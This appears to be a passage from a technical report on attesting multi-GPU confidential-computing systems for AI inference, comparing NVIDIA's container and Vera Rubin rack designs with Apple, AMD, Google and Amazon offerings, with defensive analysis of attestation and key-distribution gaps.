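An operator can avoid the problem by keeping both phases in one server and moving the cache over encrypted NVLink, which keeps most of its usual speed. This works only for models that fit on part of a server. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K2 would fit on four B200s, but an 8-bit copy would not.

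### What NVIDIA's container architecture attests

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs. Kubernetes assigns a pod to a server, where Kata Containers starts a small VM for that pod alone. Software in the VM prepares the GPUs and starts the containers. An agent in the VM then attests the machine and sets the GPUs to their ready state. A policy inside the VM blocks host commands that the owner hasn't allowed, including the administrator's command line that worried Schambach and colleagues.

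Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, does the checking. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide, when a program needs a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model, components in the VM collect evidence from the CPU and GPU and send it to Trustee. Trustee passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service by default, compares the results with the owner's policies, and releases the secret if they comply. NVIDIA calls this composite attestation, but it combines evidence from only the CPU and GPUs of one VM.

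The largest unit the architecture attests is therefore one server, and the release notes up to version 1.1.0 list no feature for a group of VMs. Attestation is also optional for a pod that doesn't need secrets. So a group could include a server that nobody has checked, unless the other members require evidence.

An owner could build a rough form of group attestation from the existing parts. Trustee could release the same signing key to every pod that passes its checks, and the pods could accept any partner with a certificate signed with that key. The certificate would show that the partner, or someone with the partner's key, had once passed the checks. It wouldn't show which layers the partner held or whether the owner had since withdrawn approval. Giving each pod its own certificate, with its position in the group and an expiry date, would fix much of this, but the owner would have to write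 that logic.

A customer also has no direct way to check Trustee. Trustee doesn't need confidential-computing hardware, and NVIDIA recommends running it in a separate trusted environment. This suits an AI developer who runs Trustee to protect secret weights, but a hospital that uses the model would have to trust the developer's verifier. By contrast, the service in EnclaveX runs in a TEE that the hospital could attest.

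NVIDIA warns that the attestation token for a VM with many GPUs can exceed the size limit of a web request's header, and advises administrators to turn off the verbose format. A verifier that combined evidence from several servers in one token would reach that limit sooner.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, initially on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google Cloud that uses NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine that belongs to PCC, so an operator can't quietly add hardware. Software attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A separate confidential VM, isolated from outside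 inputs, holds the attested keys.

These measures resemble parts of a coordinator, but a ledger of approved machines doesn't show which of them are working on the same request. Apple's security guide has a chapter on "transitive trust", according to its contents list as captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. In the chapter's summary, PCC nodes validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, so the device checks one node and that node checks the next. Another chapter covers an agent that coordinates calls to tools on several nodes.

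Calling a tool on another machine connects the two machines less closely than splitting a model's layers between them. The inference chapter's one-line summary doesn't mention a split model or a list of the servers that hold its parts, but a summary that short could easily leave them out. Apple also wrote that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually during the summer preview, and that an updated guide would follow later in the year.

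Neither NVIDIA's architecture nor EnclaveX attests a group of GPU servers as one unit, and nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a system that does so while the servers share a model. A customer with a 2 TB model on two B200 servers would have to write the checks the servers run on each other, the member list and the rules for replacing a server, or pay someone to do it. The other option is hardware that covers more GPUs with a single attestation result, as NVIDIA intends with its Vera Rubin rack.

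## The Vera Rubin rack: 72 GPUs presented as one trusted system

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs. NVIDIA presented it at the CES trade show in January 2026 and listed rack-scale confidential computing among the new features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). In its technical description of the platform, NVIDIA calls the rack the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Its page on confidential computing describes "a unified security domain" that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA counts Rubin as its third generation of confidential computing, after Hopper and Blackwell.

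The rack would solve the worst practical problem of the two-server design, in which encrypted data had to detour through two CPUs and a network card, because its GPUs exchange data over NVLink. NVIDIA currently specifies 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per Rubin GPU, down from 3.6 TB/s in January. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU could send the 2.2 GB cache of a 32,000-token prompt in about 1.5 milliseconds at full speed. A 400-gigabit network card needs about 45 milliseconds, even without encryption.

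### How the rack is divided

The rack holds 18 compute trays, which slide in like drawers. Each tray has two "superchips", each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs, for a total of two CPUs and four GPUs. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so a tray has 1,152 GB of GPU memory.

| Model | Weights | Trays needed | Nominal memory left for the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 1 | 152 GB |
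| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,561 GB | 2 | 743 GB |
| Kimi K2 at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 2 | 304 GB |

An 8-bit trillion-parameter model fits in one tray, which a verifier can treat much like the B200 server, but with four GPUs instead of eight. The two larger models need more than one tray, and a service with many users would spread even the smallest model over several trays to make room for the cache.

### What the older racks lack

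The previous rack, Grace Blackwell NVL72, has the same numbers of GPUs and CPUs, but uses the older Blackwell GPUs and Grace CPUs. The CPU was its weak point for confidential computing, which NVIDIA's comparison table lists as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. A preliminary NVIDIA datasheet from June 2026 adds that Vera supports trusted execution environments for a single CPU and for a whole rack.

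Without that feature, a Blackwell GPU in a Grace rack can still sign a report about itself. But the CPU can't run a confidential VM or sign a quote, so a remote customer can't check the program that collected the 72 GPU reports.

In October 2026, NVIDIA nevertheless extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, according to the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). In the same announcement, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a mode in which an AI developer rents whole servers and runs its own software directly on them, with no hypervisor from the cloud company.

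This probably explains how a rack can support confidential computing when its CPU doesn't. A confidential VM protects a customer from somebody else's hypervisor, and a bare-metal server has no hypervisor. The developer still needs evidence that the server started only the developer's own software. On Grace, that evidence has to come from something other than a CPU quote, such as a separate security chip that records each stage of the boot. The weights and prompts also pass through the CPU's memory, and if the January table still holds, no TEE on the CPU encrypts them there.

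Memory is a greater concern on Vera because it comes on removable modules, which NVIDIA chose partly because technicians can replace them easily. An attacker with physical access to the machine could in principle fit an interposer between a module and its socket, much as with PCIe, so protecting the rack against such an attacker depends on Vera encrypting the data it writes to memory.

### How many reports

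A verdict on the whole rack would draw on these parts:

| Component | Number in the rack | When the verifier needs its report |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 72 | Always |
| Vera CPUs | 36 | Always, though two CPUs that run one operating system may share one quote |
| NVLink 6 switch chips | 36 | If the switches can read the data they forward |
| ConnectX-9 network boards | 72 | If the cards may read GPU or VM memory directly |
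| BlueField-4 processors | At least one per tray | If they handle readable data |

The first three rows total 144 components. If each tray runs one operating system across its two CPUs, there are 18 quotes instead of 36, and the verifier has 126 signed items to check, compared with nine for an eight-GPU Blackwell server.

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, a separate computer that handles networking, storage and administration for the main CPUs. NVIDIA describes a trust architecture for it called ASTRA, which gives the data centre's operator a single point from which to set up and isolate machines. In this architecture, the operator trusts the BlueField. A customer whose adversary is the operator should treat the BlueField as untrusted and let it carry only encrypted data.

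A computer can easily handle this many signatures. The harder problem is that the 18 trays are separate machines. NVLink lets GPUs in different trays exchange data directly, but each tray starts up by itself, runs its own operating system, and can fail or restart alone. A model that spans two trays therefore runs in at least two VMs, each with its own memory key and quote. All the gaps in the two-server case also apply here, including the question of which layers each member holds. Checking every pair of the 18 members in both directions would take 306 one-way checks, compared with 36 using a coordinator.

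Encrypting the links makes this more pressing, because the keys have to be distributed. On an eight-GPU Blackwell server, one driver in one VM has a secure session with all eight GPUs and could distribute the NVLink keys itself. In the rack, the driver in each tray reaches only its own four GPUs. The 72 GPUs form 2,556 pairs, and 2,448 of them, about 96%, join GPUs in different trays. Before a GPU in tray 1 can share a key with a GPU in tray 18, two VMs with no existing trust in each other must establish that they belong to the same customer and both run approved software. Without that step, the customer's GPU could have an encrypted link to a GPU that someone else controls.

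### The method NVIDIA's engineers described in June

NVIDIA's attestation engineers acknowledge that the rack is several machines. The abstract of Nertney and Gilson's June 2026 talk refers to a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing, where a node is one machine in a cluster. It describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. It does not specify whether one tray acts as coordinator, what the signed evidence contains, or how the keys for the links reach the GPUs.

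The abstract lists the NVSwitch chips, which Blackwell's eight-GPU mode leaves outside the trust boundary, among the parts to attest. It also announces an extension to "out-of-band" attestation. In-band evidence comes through the driver on the machine that runs the model, while out-of-band evidence comes through a separate management channel, which would let an operator check every device in a rack without relying on the software running there. That suits a cloud company looking after its own fleet, and Sun and colleagues, one of them from NVIDIA, wrote their draft token format for the same kind of reader. A tenant can use out-of-band evidence too, since a signature stays valid whoever delivers it, but the tenant then needs another way to tie the reports to its own VMs.

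Nertney and Gilson also complain of uneven implementations across the industry and of gaps in the standards for attestation policy, the rules for deciding which evidence is good enough. These gaps matter in practice for a rack, because its policy needs rules not only for individual GPUs, such as a minimum firmware version, but also for what happens when 143 of 144 parts pass.

### Whether the switches can add again

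In confidential mode, Blackwell can't use SHARP, which lets NVSwitch chips do the addition in an all-reduce. NVIDIA advertises SHARP for the Vera Rubin rack and claims it cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and the time for tensor-parallel work by up to 20%.

The first number follows from arithmetic. In a ring all-reduce over 72 GPUs, each GPU sends 1.97 times the size of its partial result. If the switch does the addition, each GPU sends its partial result only once, which cuts the data it sends by 49%.

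Either the switches in the Rubin rack decrypt the data to add it, or customers give up this saving when they turn on confidential mode. The "unified security domain" is described as including the interconnects, and the engineers say they intend to attest the switches. Both suggest that the switches decrypt the data, but neither confirms it. If they do, the customer regains some speed but has to trust 36 more chips whose closed firmware has access to activations. This would be the same arrangement as Hopper's, but with encryption on the wires.

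The rack is also built to change while it runs, so the results of attestation at start-up can go out of date. NVIDIA says that technicians can swap switch trays without shutting the rack down, that traffic moves to other routes when a switch goes offline, and that switches can take software updates in service. By NVIDIA's bandwidth figures, the 36 switch chips sit in nine trays of four. If a technician replaced one tray at noon, that morning's attestation would cover the four chips removed but not the four that replaced them. A sound design would keep new switches out of the encrypted fabric until they had passed the same checks, and would tell the customer that the set of switches had changed.

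### Slogans and evidence

Press coverage of the January announcement was enthusiastic. VentureBeat wrote that the rack "encrypts every bus" and that security leaders could now verify their configurations cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers. Zilliz, a database company, repeats "cryptographic proof of compliance" in an FAQ about the platform.

A chip can sign measurements, and a verifier can report that they match a list of expected values, but this doesn't prove that a hospital complies with a privacy law. NVIDIA is more careful in its FAQ, where it writes that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and refers customers to their security, privacy and compliance teams.

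To check a slogan like this, a customer should look for a published format for the rack's evidence, reference values for every type of chip in it, and verifier code that anyone can run. NVIDIA already runs the necessary services, which it groups as its Attestation Suite and advertises for anything from one GPU to a global fleet. For single GPUs and eight-GPU servers, it also publishes the claims, sample output and source code that customers of earlier generations rely on.

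NVIDIA's documents from April and July 2026 lag well behind its announcement of the rack. An April copy of the draft *Supported Platforms* for its container software lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with AMD and Intel CPUs, but neither Rubin nor Vera. NVIDIA's July account of the technology describes groups of up to eight GPUs and a verification service that combines GPU reports with measurements from AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. Vera is an Arm processor, so its quote will differ from both, and every verifier and key broker that handles CPU evidence will need code for it. NVIDIA's FAQ now lists Rubin among the supported platforms, but only in general terms. A buyer who wants the rack mode should still ask for the exact driver and verifier versions and a sample of the evidence from a full rack.

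The outside measurements of speed don't cover the rack either. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Yin and Wang all tested at most eight GPUs in one server, so their results give no basis for judging NVIDIA's claim that the rack brings "near-unencrypted performance" to rack scale. The delay per exchange on Blackwell came mostly from bookkeeping in closed firmware, and a 72-GPU group has many more exchanges to track.

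Vera Rubin may reduce the slowdown from moving weights to the GPU. On AMD and Intel servers, the weights travel over PCIe, through either bounce buffers or the unfinished TDISP support. A Vera CPU connects to its GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a direct 1.8 TB/s chip-to-chip link with one address space for the memory on both sides. NVIDIA makes both chips, so it doesn't have to wait for Intel, AMD and the Linux developers. As with TDX Connect, the direct path may let a GPU with compromised firmware reach more of the VM's memory.

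### Who is protected from whom

NVIDIA now offers confidential computing on bare metal, in containers and in VMs, and the choice affects whom the workload is protected from. With containers and VMs, the hardware isolates the workload from privileged host software, whoever runs it. On bare metal, NVIDIA places the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary, but "the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted."

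This arrangement is reasonable for an AI developer worried about its weights, because the developer controls the whole machine and trusts its own staff. It does much less for a hospital that sends records to the developer's model. The developer's administrators can log in to the host and could read prompts as they arrive, and a report that the hardware is genuine wouldn't reveal this. With a confidential VM running measured software, the hospital can check for itself that administrators have no way in. A phrase like "rack-scale confidential computing" doesn't specify which mode the provider uses, so customers have to ask. The first racks with a named cloud offering use bare metal.

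### What customers can rent

NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production. On 1 October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud company CoreWeave was offering the rack.

None of the cloud plans below specifies confidential mode on that rack. On 21 October, CoreWeave wrote that it "intends to extend" NVIDIA's protection across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, beginning with select bare-metal environments. It names HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller server due in the last quarter of 2026, as the system for this. Google Cloud planned to open its Vera Rubin machines, called A5X, to customers in Europe in November, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*. But for rack-scale confidential computing, Google names A4X Max, which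 uses the older Grace Blackwell racks. 界面新闻 also lists Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, without tying any of them to a particular system, and reports that Cohere plans to use the bare-metal mode in Model Vault, its hosted service.

The racks that a large cloud has publicly matched with the feature are therefore the ones whose CPU lacks it. For Vera Rubin NVL72, there are statements of intent.

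The smaller HGX Rubin NVL8 server, which has eight Rubin GPUs and ordinary x86 CPUs, may suit many customers better than the rack. If its GPUs have the same 288 GB as those in the rack, the server has 2,304 GB and can hold Kimi K2 at 16 bits, which needed two B200 servers. If one confidential VM can hold all eight GPUs, as on Blackwell, the verifier again checks nine signed items and one quote, and no separate VMs have to authenticate each other. However, Kimi K2 would leave only about 300 GB for the cache, which limits how many long conversations the server can keep open.

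### AMD, Google and Amazon

Large AI developers often run the same model on several makers' chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, argues that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre on which its owner deploys it. Even a perfectly secure NVIDIA rack doesn't protect a model's weights if they are also deployed somewhere less secure.

AMD's counterpart is Helios, a rack that also joins 72 GPUs. Its links follow UALink, an open standard from a group of companies that includes AMD. The standard's security layer, UALinkSec, encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators, but it is optional, so a given rack may not use it. Outsiders can study that design more fully than NVLink's encryption, for which NVIDIA hasn't named the cipher. SEV-TIO, AMD's method for admitting a GPU to a confidential VM, still lacked full Linux support in early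 2026. Helios also spreads its GPUs over many trays, so AMD too has to establish trust between separate machines.

Google connects its accelerators, called TPUs, in groups of up to thousands of chips. The nearest thing it has described to group attestation is Private AI Compute, a service from late 2025 that runs its Gemini models on TPUs for tasks too heavy for a phone. Google says the machines in the service check each other's attestations and encrypt the data they exchange, as a model split across machines requires. Google designs the chips, runs the buildings and writes the software, so the attestation mostly limits what its own employees can do. A developer that rents TPUs and wants to keep its weights from Google needs evidence with at least one signature that Google doesn't control.

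Amazon builds its cloud on Nitro, a set of dedicated cards and a small hypervisor that take over work the host would otherwise do. In 2025 Amazon extended attestation to ordinary rented machines, including those with AI chips such as its own Trainium. The customer prepares a disk image, and Nitro signs measurements of the software that one machine started. Amazon's larger unit, the UltraServer, joined four machines and 64 chips in its Trainium2 version, so a customer would receive four signed statements and have to tie them together. Because Amazon signs all four itself, they are enough for a customer worried about a careless administrator, but they still require trusting Amazon.
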